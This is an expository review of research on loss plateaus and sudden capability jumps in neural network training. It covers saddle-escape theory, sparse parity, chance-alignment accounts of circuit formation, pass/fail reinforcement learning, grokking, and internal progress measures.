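Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved a result about deep networks with smooth nonlinear steps that closely follows the product model. They gave the first r layers small initial weights of size ε and the others weights of ordinary size. The first plateau then lasts for a time that

- does not depend on ε if r = 1,
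- grows like log(1/ε) if r = 2,
- grows like 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more.

How the escape time grows as the starting size shrinks depends on how many layers start small. The total number of layers, their width and the choice of nonlinearity change only the constant in front. Similarly, in the toy model, a tenfold smaller start adds 2.3 units to the wait for two parts but multiplies it by about ten for three. In simulations with one to six small layers, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each number of small layers at a single starting size, then accurately predicted the escape times at the other sizes.

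The theorem assumes gradient flow, a squared loss and a single output, and it covers only the first plateau. It also requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target, which parity tasks lack because no single input carries any information about the answer. Even when there are several features to learn, the network in this setting leaves the first saddle once and learns something about all of them together. A plateau followed by a drop in the loss therefore need not mean that the network has acquired one complete skill.

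Most results on later plateaus concern two-layer networks. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) approximate training as alternating between two phases. During a plateau, "dormant" neurons with very small weights slowly turn towards directions that correlate with the remaining error. The first one to grow to ordinary size becomes active, and the loss drops as all the active neurons adjust. The predicted waiting time is again logarithmic in the weights' initial size when a neuron's output is a product of two weights, and follows a power law when it is a product of more.

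A network learned to add whole numbers from 0 to 19 on a circular scale, where 19 + 1 is 0. The researchers represented each number by a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves. The network learned the waves one at a time, from strongest to weakest, as the method had predicted.

Kunin and colleagues also expect the training path to approach a series of instantaneous jumps from saddle to saddle as the initial weights shrink to zero, if time is sped up to compensate for the growing wait. They proved that their method matches this limit in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own product of two weights, but there is still no general proof. In the original time units, the jumps still take time, and in the two-part model the rise takes 2.2 units however small the starting values are.

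*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives the broadest account so far. It treats neurons, convolutional kernels (the small filters in image networks) and attention heads all as "units", and shows that a stationary point of a network with few units is also a stationary point of any wider network of the same type. A wide network on a plateau can therefore compute exactly what a narrower one would at the end of its training.

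The framework also separates two causes of staged learning. In linear networks, the stages come from the data, because some directions correlate with the target more strongly than others. When the researchers made all the correlations equal, every plateau except the first disappeared. In linear attention, the stages come from the initial weights. The head with the largest initial weights grows much faster than the others, so equal correlations shortened the plateaus without eliminating them. Adding heads also shortened them, because the largest initial weights are then closer in size.

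These networks are much simpler than language models. The 2026 analysis of stationary points applies to deep networks, but its analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, with simulations for deeper ones. It also identifies two-layer networks with tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity, as a likely exception, because the simple early structure of their weights doesn't lead them to the next saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) characterises the escape from the first saddle in deep networks with ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero. Whether deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training remained an open problem according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

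### Where the model breaks

Almost all of this theory assumes small initial weights. In the three-part model, raising the starting value from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the transition share from 2% to 20%, and raising it to 0.3 increases the share to 62%. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend in linear attention, where larger initial weights shortened every plateau and the largest produced a smooth exponential decline. They note that starting values used in practice often fall between the two regimes and give curves that look like a mixture of both.

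The 2026 framework predicts plateaus even when the initial weights are large, as long as they are close to a configuration that acts like a narrower network. Simulations of linear networks confirmed this. The loss dropped immediately, then went through plateaus and further drops.

A small starting value in the model could also represent weights of ordinary size that are poorly aligned with the directions a circuit needs. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.03 with any given one. Circuits in language models might therefore start as products of small numbers. This is a plausible extension of the theory, but none of the theorems above establishes it.

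The wait is also shorter when one part is useful by itself. Adding a term of 0.05(1 − a₁)² to the loss, for example, makes the first of the three parts slightly useful alone. That part then grows without the others, and the wait falls from 98 units to about 10. Label copying is such a part in the picture task of Singh and colleagues, where it helped before matching worked. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds a similar order in a small attention model. During the first stage of training, the query and key weights stay about as small as they began, while other weights become organised around a single pattern in the data. Real circuits may therefore be products in which some factors grow early for other reasons and the plateau depends on how many are still small.

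The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter even more. Under gradient flow, a tiny gradient produces a tiny step. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so the step depends much less on how large the gradient is. If every part grows at the same constant speed whatever its gradient, the three-part model has a transition share of 52%, and shrinking the starting value no longer reduces that share.

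Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update to each weight matrix so that all the matrix's directions change by similar amounts. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon keeps directions in deep linear networks, and heads in linear attention, from growing one after another.

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models with Adam, and they still show sudden jumps in capability. This may be partly because of noise. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small sample of text, and on a plateau the random error in that estimate can be much larger than the gradient. Adam then divides the estimate by the size of the noise, so a weak gradient again produces slow progress. The multiplicative account could still be correct in this form, but the waiting times above would no longer apply. Testing it would require varying the optimizer and the batch size while tracking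 the circuit's parts.

Noise also acts on the parts directly. If one of two parts starts at 0.01 and the other at −0.01, gradient flow shrinks both towards zero and never leaves the saddle, but a slight random push would let them escape. Rawal and DeWeese point out that the standard guarantees of a quick escape through noise require the loss surface to curve downwards at the saddle. With three or more small parts, the surface there is flat to second order, so those guarantees don't apply.

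In the three-part model, half of the wait passes while the parts grow from 0.01 to 0.02, so the timing is very sensitive to small early differences. If the parts started at 0.005 in one run and 0.02 in another, the runs would reach 10% performance at about times 198 and 48, and then rise along the same curve.

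## When no part is rewarded alone: parity and the search for a circuit

In the product-of-parts model, completing a single part earns a little credit, but in *sparse parity*, a problem computer scientists use to study the limits of learning, it earns none.

Each example is a string of 100 random bits, labelled "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones at three positions, say 7, 42 and 88. The learner is given only the strings and labels, and has to find the three positions from 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 possible triples.

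Suppose the learner has already identified positions 7 and 42, and a string has a 1 and a 0 there. The label is "even" if position 88 holds a 1 and "odd" if it holds a 0, and both are equally likely. A learner that predicts from a triple with two right positions therefore scores 50%, the same as one whose three positions are all wrong. The correct triple scores 100% and the other 161,699 all score 50%, so a wrong triple's score doesn't show how close it is.

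### Cheap in data, expensive in computation

Each labelled string rules out about half of the wrong triples, so 25 strings nearly always leave only the right one. The hard part is finding it. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, describe a lower bound for methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does. To find k relevant bits among n, such a method needs a number of steps that grows roughly like n^k. For 100 bits, n^k is a million when three bits matter and 100 million when four do. (Algebra avoids this cost by treating the labels as a system of equations, but it breaks down if even a few labels are wrong.)

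The transformers trained by Baherwani and colleagues failed on most 32-bit versions of the linear map, but not when each output depended on a single input or on all 32. The number of possible input combinations may explain this. There are 4,960 ways to choose three inputs out of 32, but only 32 ways to choose one and one way to choose them all.

The cost falls sharply if the target rewards some of the parts separately. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden inputs among d. Each input is +1 or −1, so a product of inputs gives their parity:

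z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The single product is a sparse parity, and a learner's error doesn't fall until it has found all four inputs. The sum is a *staircase*. Finding z₁ lowers the average squared error from 4 to 3. Once the learner knows z₁, it can use the term z₁z₂ to find z₂, which lowers the error to 2, and it finds the other two inputs the same way, lowering the error to 1 and then 0. The number of training steps grows like d for the staircase and like d³ for the single product. With d = 100 inputs, that is a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the single product, up to constant factors.

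Abbe and colleagues generalise this with a quantity they call the *leap*. It is the largest number of new inputs introduced by any term of the target, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The number of steps grows like d^(leap − 1), or like d if the leap is 1. Adding the term z₁z₂z₃z₄ to a parity of eight inputs cuts the growth from d⁷ to d³, because the learner can then find the inputs four at a time. In a simulation with 100 inputs and terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, the error fell in stages, with plateaus between them.

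The general rule is a conjecture. The proof covers only two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, a modified training procedure and a restricted class of targets. For targets with a leap of 1, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) proves that such a staircase is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for very wide two-layer networks to learn from a number of examples proportional to d.

Circuits in language models probably lie between the two extremes, with some parts that help early, as label copying did in the picture task, and others that do not.

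### Flat loss, growing weights

If partial solutions aren't rewarded, it is not obvious how gradient descent finds the answer. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of two to four bits in inputs of 10 to 30 bits, including ordinary two-layer networks, small transformers and even single neurons with a wave-shaped response. All could learn the task in at most 100,000 steps, using an amount of computation near the known limit. Most showed no progress for a long time and then improved rapidly.

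Several observations count against the idea that random noise in training changes the weights until they happen to hit the right combination. A blind search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so a few runs should finish almost immediately, but none of a million did. Runs with the same initial weights but different data finished at similar times, so the starting point mattered more than the later noise. Blind search should also speed up in proportion to the number of neurons searching in parallel, but beyond a certain width, extra neurons gave almost no benefit.

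Barak and colleagues propose that the gradient contains a faint signal from the start. A neuron with equal weights on all its inputs computes something like a majority vote over the whole string. That vote depends very slightly on each of a great many combinations of bits, including the right one, so the average gradient is larger on the relevant weights than on the others.

When only four of 101 bits matter, the standard formula for majority votes gives an average gradient of about 0.0004 on each relevant weight and 0.00001 on each irrelevant one. A learner would have to average over roughly three million examples to distinguish the larger gradient from sampling noise. But as the relevant weights grow, so does the network's correlation with the label. Finding only some of the relevant positions would not lower the loss, but the network doesn't have to find them one at a time, because its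 initial output is already slightly correlated with the parity of nearly every candidate set of positions, and training strengthens the correlation with the right one.

To follow this process exactly, the researchers analysed an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of inputs. Its relevant weights grow much as the parts do in the product-of-parts model. They proved that, with three or more parts, the share of training time spent at an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows.

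They also found a progress measure for ordinary networks, the largest distance any weight has moved from its initial value. It rose steadily while the loss and the error stayed flat, which is good evidence that a network can make progress during a plateau. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires very large batches, but the experiments worked even with one example at a time. The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power, the error fell in a nearly straight line from the beginning.

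### Circuit formation as a rare event

Chance has a much larger role in the account by Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*. On this view, the useful parts of a circuit form early, and the network then waits for the remaining parts to line up at the same moment by accident. The model comes from nucleation, the process by which a crystal starts to grow only once enough molecules happen to come together. The rate at which circuits form is

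rate = N · ν · σ · e^(−βK) − D.

Here N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, ν is how often attempts occur, and σ measures how strongly the training data favour the capability. K is the number of parts that must align together, and each additional part multiplies the expected wait by e^β. D is the rate at which training breaks up partly formed circuits.

Dong tested whether learning time depends only on the number of missing parts by training two-layer transformers to report the parity of K bits in a short window. Some networks had already learned to use some of these bits, one at a time. When a network still had three bits to find, the median time was 4,550 steps for three-bit parity, 6,225 for four-bit parity and 5,412 for five-bit parity. The longest median was only 1.37 times the shortest, so the total size of the circuit made little difference.

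The agreement is less precise than these ratios suggest, because the 95% interval for each median spans at least a factor of six. The data would also fit moderate growth with circuit size. The pattern still bears on how the network searches. If the window holds five bits, there are ten ways to choose three of them when none is in place, but only one way to choose the last three when two already are. A network that just tried combinations should have been much faster in the second case.

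Dong looked for attention heads in the Pythia models that were individually necessary for a capability, then switched them off one at a time. The seven capabilities included copying, counting, subject–verb agreement and indirect object identification. If each of K parts contributed equally, losing one should leave 1 − 1/K of the performance, or 50–83% for circuits of two to six parts. The median left was 17%. Performance fell below the equal-share prediction in all 32 combinations of capability, model size and checkpoint where that prediction could be distinguished from all-or-nothing behaviour. In 22 of them, it also met a stricter threshold of at most 25% remaining. Switching off a different head at random left performance at 100%.

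This shows that the finished circuits work as conjunctions, but the way heads were selected favours that result, because a head counted as a part only if removing it did serious damage. In larger models late in training, no single head was necessary for copying, since others could take over. The damage from removing a head also does not show that the head was useless while the circuit was forming.

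The theory also concerns the data. Dong mixed passages with repeated tokens into the training text of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Induction never appeared in 12 runs where these passages made up 26% of the mix or less, but it appeared in four of five runs at 28%. Larger batches did not help below the threshold. A model that switched immediately to a richer mix took about 500 steps to acquire induction, and one that first trained on plain text for 600 steps took about 1,100. After 3,600 steps of plain text, the same mix no longer produced induction, although the model's loss had fallen smoothly throughout. Resetting only the query and key weights restored the ability to learn it in all six runs, which suggests that the heads' attention had become tied to other uses.

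Such experiments can easily go wrong. In an early version of the task, the network had to add up K preceding numbers on a circular scale. For K = 3 and above, it learned a shortcut that needed only two pieces of information, whatever K was. Six-part problems then took less time than three-part ones, and Dong withdrew the estimate of time per part that relied on these results.

The formula for waiting times assumes *mixing*, which nobody has proved for transformers. Mixing means that during the plateau the network's weights change quickly enough that their values soon stop depending on earlier ones, so each stretch of training is an independent attempt to find the circuit. The evidence is also limited to two families of language models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and some experiments have only two or three runs per condition.

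### Steady amplification or chance alignment

Many of the facts above fit both accounts. Each predicts a long plateau and an amount of training that rises steeply with the number of parts. In the product-of-parts model, which is deterministic, the length of the plateau also depends on how many parts are missing, as in Dong's parity experiment. Setting one factor to zero also makes the whole product zero, so the damage to the Pythia circuits doesn't favour either account.

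The distribution of waiting times is more informative. If a circuit forms by accident, the wait is memoryless, meaning that a network that has waited 50,000 steps is no closer to success than one that has just begun. The standard deviation of such waits is as large as their mean. Steady amplification from similar starting points gives waits of similar length. Dong summarises the spread with a number that is 1 for memoryless waits and grows as they become more regular. It was about 220 in easy versions of the adding task and 1.2 to 1.3 in the hardest ones. In the hard versions, networks with more heads also succeeded proportionally sooner, as expected if each head were another chance for the circuit to form by accident.

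This is the best evidence for chance alignment, but it conflicts with the absence of early successes in the experiments of Barak and colleagues. Dong's explanation is that networks succeed by amplification when the signal in each batch is clear and by accident when noise obscures it. This is plausible but incomplete, because a weak but consistent signal can add up over many noisy batches. Barak and colleagues proved that training succeeds with batches of any size for their idealised network.

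The variation may also come from the initial weights, which differed between Dong's runs. In the three-part product, halving the starting strength doubles the wait, so a wide spread across seeds can arise without any luck during training. Dong also acknowledges that the network solved the hardest versions of the adding task by the shortcut.

In language models, the evidence for a blind wait is weaker still. Dong found that induction appears about 1.24 times as late in training as the previous-token head it depends on. This ratio, fitted to five Pythia models, predicted the timing in six others with a median error of 5%. If the remaining wait were memoryless, the typical error would be about 12%, so the prediction seems too accurate for a process governed by chance, though six models is a small sample. Each extra part multiplies the wait by an estimated 1.26 in these models, compared with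 at least 11 in the parity task. Dong concludes that most parts of real circuits form in stages, with only a small joint step at the end, rather than through a blind search.

One could test this directly by saving a network at several points along a plateau and training many copies from each point on different data. If the plateau ends through steady amplification, copies from later points would leave it sooner, and copies from the same point would leave it at about the same time. If it ends through chance alignment, the remaining time would have the same average and spread wherever the copies started.

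The answer affects what kind of discreteness a capability has. If training amplifies a signal, a network halfway along the plateau has a half-developed circuit, even though it cannot yet do the task. If the parts come together by chance, the network may have no more of the missing part after 90,000 training steps than after 10,000. The capability would still be only effectively discrete, but no long period of hidden progress would precede it.

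### When only complete success counts

A similar problem arises in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a common way of improving language models at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final result and 0 for anything else. If an answer needs K steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability q, the whole answer is right with probability q^K.

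For a problem with 20 steps, the model succeeds about once in a million attempts if q is 0.5, once in 1,250 if q is 0.7, 12% of the time if q is 0.9, and 82% of the time if q is 0.99. With 768 answers per training step, a model with a q of 0.5 would produce a correct answer about once every 1,400 training steps, while a model with a q of 0.7 would do so more than once every two training steps.

Ordinary training on text always provides some gradient, however small, but a pass/fail reward provides none until the model happens to produce a complete success. The usual method, GRPO, compares the scores of several answers to the same problem, and if they all fail, there is no difference to learn from. The start of learning therefore depends on chance. After that, each success makes the next one more likely. The pass/fail score is used here to train the model as well as to measure it.

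Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, observed such a plateau in Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. In their puzzles, the model had to write a program in an invented language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model failed every puzzle in the chosen family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement. When the researchers instead rewarded the proportion of test cases each program passed, this score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but almost no programs were fully correct.

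Training succeeded when the researchers used the two rewards in sequence, warming up on partial credit and then switching to pass/fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs were correct, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Much of this plateau may have gone into amplifying rare successes, and it was probably not just a wait for the first one. Each training step included 768 programs, so a success rate of only 0.1% would have supplied about three correct programs every four steps.

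Sun and colleagues made the jump happen earlier by saving correct programs and showing them to the model again, although performance then climbed more slowly. Telling the model which tests it had failed also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable. Practice on another family of puzzles could replace the warm-up if that family involved the same kind of pattern matching, but practice on a similarly difficult family that involved comparing numbers did not help. On a harder family, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even with the warm-up.

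Training on easier problems can help a model learn harder ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied a simplified transformer that could already perform each single step of a task and had to learn to chain them. They proved that the gradient from problems with L steps is roughly proportional to q^L · (1 − q). Long problems therefore contribute almost nothing until q is high, while short ones contribute early and raise q for problems of every length. If the next length up is only a few times longer, it becomes learnable before the gradient from the shorter problems has faded, but if the gap is much larger, training stalls in between. The size of the gap affects how long it takes for success on the longer problems to start rising, but in both cases the rise is quick once it begins.

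The same pattern appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to multiply whole numbers. When trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, the model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. With a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths in order, and accuracy on each began to rise soon after accuracy on the previous one. With only three, six and nine digits, accuracy plateaued for a long time before the model learned the six-digit problems, and it stayed at zero on the nine-digit ones. The theory treats harder problems purely as longer ones, which suits multiplication but not problems that need an idea the model lacks.

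Easy problems do not help just because they are easy. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a model of the same size to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, and three methods designed for rare rewards did no better than ordinary training. Two of these methods score each intermediate step by how often completing the answer from that step gives a correct result, so when every completion fails, every score is zero.

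Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes allowed the model to solve the large graphs, with no change to the training method. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to check only two branches before answering. Graphs with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. To help, the easier task has to reward the parts that the harder one needs.

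Another way to shorten the wait is to show the model part of the answer. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) first showed the model all but the end of a correct solution, then revealed less as it improved. Instead of one search that succeeds at a rate of q^K, the model faces K searches that each succeed at a rate of about q. They tested this on a chain of 16 linked parities, where a random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned the chain in under 700 iterations, while ordinary supervised training followed by reinforcement learning taught it only the format. *h1* (2025) links short existing problems into longer and longer chains, and proves that this needs exponentially fewer samples than training on full-length chains from the start.

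Even so, a first success may not be enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) finds that models never learn a substantial share of the problems they initially struggle with during training, and it questions whether receiving some reward is sufficient for learning. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound steps, but reinforcing the guess does little to raise q.

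## What changes inside the network while the loss is flat

One way to tell steady strengthening from a lucky alignment is to look for changes inside the network long before its score improves. The most thorough search was in a small transformer that learned to add.

### From memorising to adding

The transformer went through *grokking*, in which a network masters its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to handle those too. Unlike in the earlier plateaus, the loss on the training examples is already near zero, and only the test loss, measured on examples outside the training set, stays high.

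In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 on a circular scale, where 112 + 1 is 0. Each epoch was one pass through the training set, which held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training also used *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

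The researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is a frequency. From the sines and cosines of two such angles, it computes those of their sum, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It needs no extra step for sums that wrap around the circular scale, because a full turn doesn't change the cosine.

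A single frequency separates the answers poorly, since the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. The most closely studied network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. Removing any of the five from the network's output raised the loss, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it.

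This knowledge gave the researchers two measures that they could compute at every checkpoint. They wrote the output scores as a sum of waves in a and b. The *restricted loss* is the loss that remains when only the waves of the five frequencies that depend on a + b are kept. For the *excluded loss*, they removed the five frequencies instead and measured the loss on the training pairs. A network that had merely memorised those pairs would barely suffer from the removal. The two measures divide training into three phases:

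| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network shifted from looking up answers to calculating them with trigonometry, while its training score stayed the same. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drove this shift, because the trigonometric circuit produces the same answers with smaller weights. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases, partly overlapping, in networks that learned other mathematical operations. It also explains why the test score improves so late. The memorised solution interferes with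 the general one, so the network performs well on new pairs only once it has learned the general solution and lost the memorised one.

The sudden rise in test accuracy therefore came after about 8,000 epochs of gradual change. It was also less sudden than it looks in many plots. If the whole rise happened during cleanup, its transition share could have been as high as a third.

When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together, so the trigonometric algorithm does not itself cause the delay in generalisation. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised.

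*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tested whether simplification causes the jump or follows it. Its transformers, trained on addition modulo 97, all memorised the training pairs within 250 steps but began to generalise anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The number of independent directions in each weight matrix that affected the outputs was at least 27 before the transition and 8 to 13 afterwards. This number fell while test accuracy was rising, which fits the idea of a cleanup. But a broader measure of the matrices' complexity fell fastest about 900 steps after the network had reached 95% accuracy. Forcing one matrix to be simple from the start either did not change when generalisation began or delayed it, and doing the same to the matrix that represents the input numbers prevented generalisation in 15 of 20 runs. A network apparently needs more capacity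 to find a compact solution than the solution itself uses.

### Variables that appear before the loss falls

Grokking depends on a small training set that the network sees many times, whereas language models see most of their text once or a few times. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that a tidy circuit for modular addition does not imply an equally tidy one for language or reasoning. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the first difference by never showing a network the same example twice. They trained transformers on ten standard algorithms, including binary addition, multiplication and several graph searches. For each computing budget, they tried many model sizes and settings and kept the best result. On six of the ten tasks, the best loss barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then fell steeply. Similar plateaus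 and drops appeared within single training runs.

The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a chosen variable from a network's internal activity, to see what the networks had learned before the drop. In binary addition, one such variable is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column overflows. The researchers used the same probes on networks with random weights as a baseline. They found that carries and other intermediate variables became readable while the loss was still flat. They call these *quiet features*, and those that appear during or after the drop *loud features*. For addition, the carries for the first few columns appeared first.

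When a network is learning binary addition, it can compute a carry without lowering its loss. Every output bit except the last, which is itself a carry, is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1: the two input bits in that column and the carry into it. This is another parity of three bits, so the carry doesn't help the network predict the output bit until it can combine the carry with both input bits.

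Naidu and colleagues then tested whether the networks used these features. They took networks with a low loss and erased the direction along which a probe read the feature, changing the activity as little as possible otherwise:

| Task | Erased variable | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after erasing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
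| Addition, 16 bits | next bit of the first number | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000085 |
| Addition, 32 bits | next bit of the first number | 0.00000000015 | 0.79 | 0.000035 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 nodes | queue of nodes to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Erasing the carry in 16-bit addition multiplied the loss by about 40 million, but this ratio is misleading because the starting loss was so small. The loss after the erasure was 0.031, which means the network still typically gave the correct token a probability of 97%. Guessing each bit would give a loss of about 0.69. The damaged network could still add fairly well, perhaps because it also represented the carry in other ways. Only the 32-bit case in the third row is a complete breakdown, and the same variable made no difference at 16 bits.

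Another limitation is that the erasures show what finished networks need, not what helped them during training. A network could learn a feature during the plateau, discard it, and later build something else in the same role. There is some sign of this in the probe results, where many of the quiet features became harder to read again after the drop. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the best-trained networks may represent the information differently. There is therefore good evidence that intermediate variables exist during the plateau, but weaker evidence that they cause the drop.

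### Shortening and lengthening the wait

Changing the network during training gives better evidence about causes. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, did this with a one-layer transformer with one attention head. Its input was a sequence of 16 numbers. It had to copy the first number as its first output, then give the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17, as each later output.

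The network learned to copy the first number almost immediately, and then its loss stopped falling. It mostly repeated itself on the other outputs, with about 80% of neighbouring outputs identical, and its internal representations of different positions became almost the same. Other tasks produced similar partial solutions. For example, a network learning to add four-digit numbers first got the leading digit of the answer right, which is the final carry and so is always 0 or 1.

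Attention changed steadily while the loss was flat. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct positions, which they knew from the task. It climbed from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, with a noticeable rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely moving. This early rise reduced the loss only slightly because the network must add two neighbours. If it attends to only one, the other could still be any number from 1 to 16, and the loss on that output falls only from 2.83 to 2.77.

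The researchers then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant throughout training. A factor of 10 made the network learn sooner, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 kept it on the plateau for much longer. They also gave new networks some of the weights from a trained network. Networks given the trained attention pattern learned the rest quickly, with no real plateau, but those given the trained feed-forward layer, which does the calculation after attention has gathered the inputs, went through the usual long plateau.

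These experiments support the conclusion that Baherwani and colleagues drew from adding a bonus to the correct attention scores. They also show that raising or lowering the measure changes how long the loss stays flat. But both groups knew the correct pattern before they began, which is rarely possible for a capability of a language model.

Gopalani and Hu found the repetition in real language models. In four Pythia models, the internal representations of successive output tokens became nearly identical within a few training steps. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the average similarity between these representations was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. This happens so early that it probably has little to do with the plateaus that precede particular capabilities much later in training.

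### Changes beneath a smooth curve

A language model's overall loss usually has no plateau, but this average can conceal sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to find them. Each training step moves the weights in many directions at once. POLCA estimates how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token, and adds up these changes over training. This gives every token a separate learning curve for each direction, and the researchers group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

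They first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the cases that involve a carry. No group was more than 51% carries. With POLCA, one group was 97% carries, although the method was given no information about carrying. They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where the groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The curves for these groups changed sharply while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was smooth.

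A sudden change in one component of the loss is good evidence of an event during training, but the event need not be a new capability. Kangaslahti and colleagues take such a breakthrough as a sign that the model "either knows the concept or doesn't know it, with little middle ground", but their results do not establish this. They date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a moment, however gradual it is. The loss can also fall along one direction while rising along another, so that the model gets no better at predicting the token. Some groups even moved in opposite ways along the same direction.

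Other researchers track the features a model represents instead of its loss. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Fitting a separate dictionary to each checkpoint makes it hard to follow a feature over time, because two dictionaries trained with different seeds contain partly different features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) instead fit a single dictionary to many checkpoints. Each feature has a separate vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

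*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a fairly consistent pattern in studies of this kind. Features for particular tokens and surface statistics form first, and more abstract ones form later. Individual features begin as noisy activity and develop into coherent concepts, and their directions keep drifting for some time after their meaning has settled.

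A feature at half its final strength is an intermediate state of the network, but whether the capability is also half present depends on where the feature acts. *Learning to Read Out* studies the last weight matrix, which turns the network's final representation into a score for each token. For a given representation, a feature in this matrix at half its final length changes the scores half as much, so it already has part of its final effect. A half-formed feature in an early layer may have no effect on the output if no later layer uses it yet.

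### What a progress measure can prove

A *progress measure* is a quantity computed from a network's internals, such as the restricted loss or the share of correct attention, that changes gradually while a circuit forms. Progress measures show that training passes through intermediate states rather than skipping them, and can spend thousands of steps in them. These circuits therefore don't form in a single jump, though this leaves open whether the change would become a true jump in much larger networks. The capability can still be effectively discrete, because a circuit can form over most of a run while the capability appears in a small part of it.

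The measures are much weaker evidence of whether a network is on its way to a capability. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive them from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could compute the restricted loss at epoch 3,000 only because they knew which five frequencies the network would use at epoch 40,000. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

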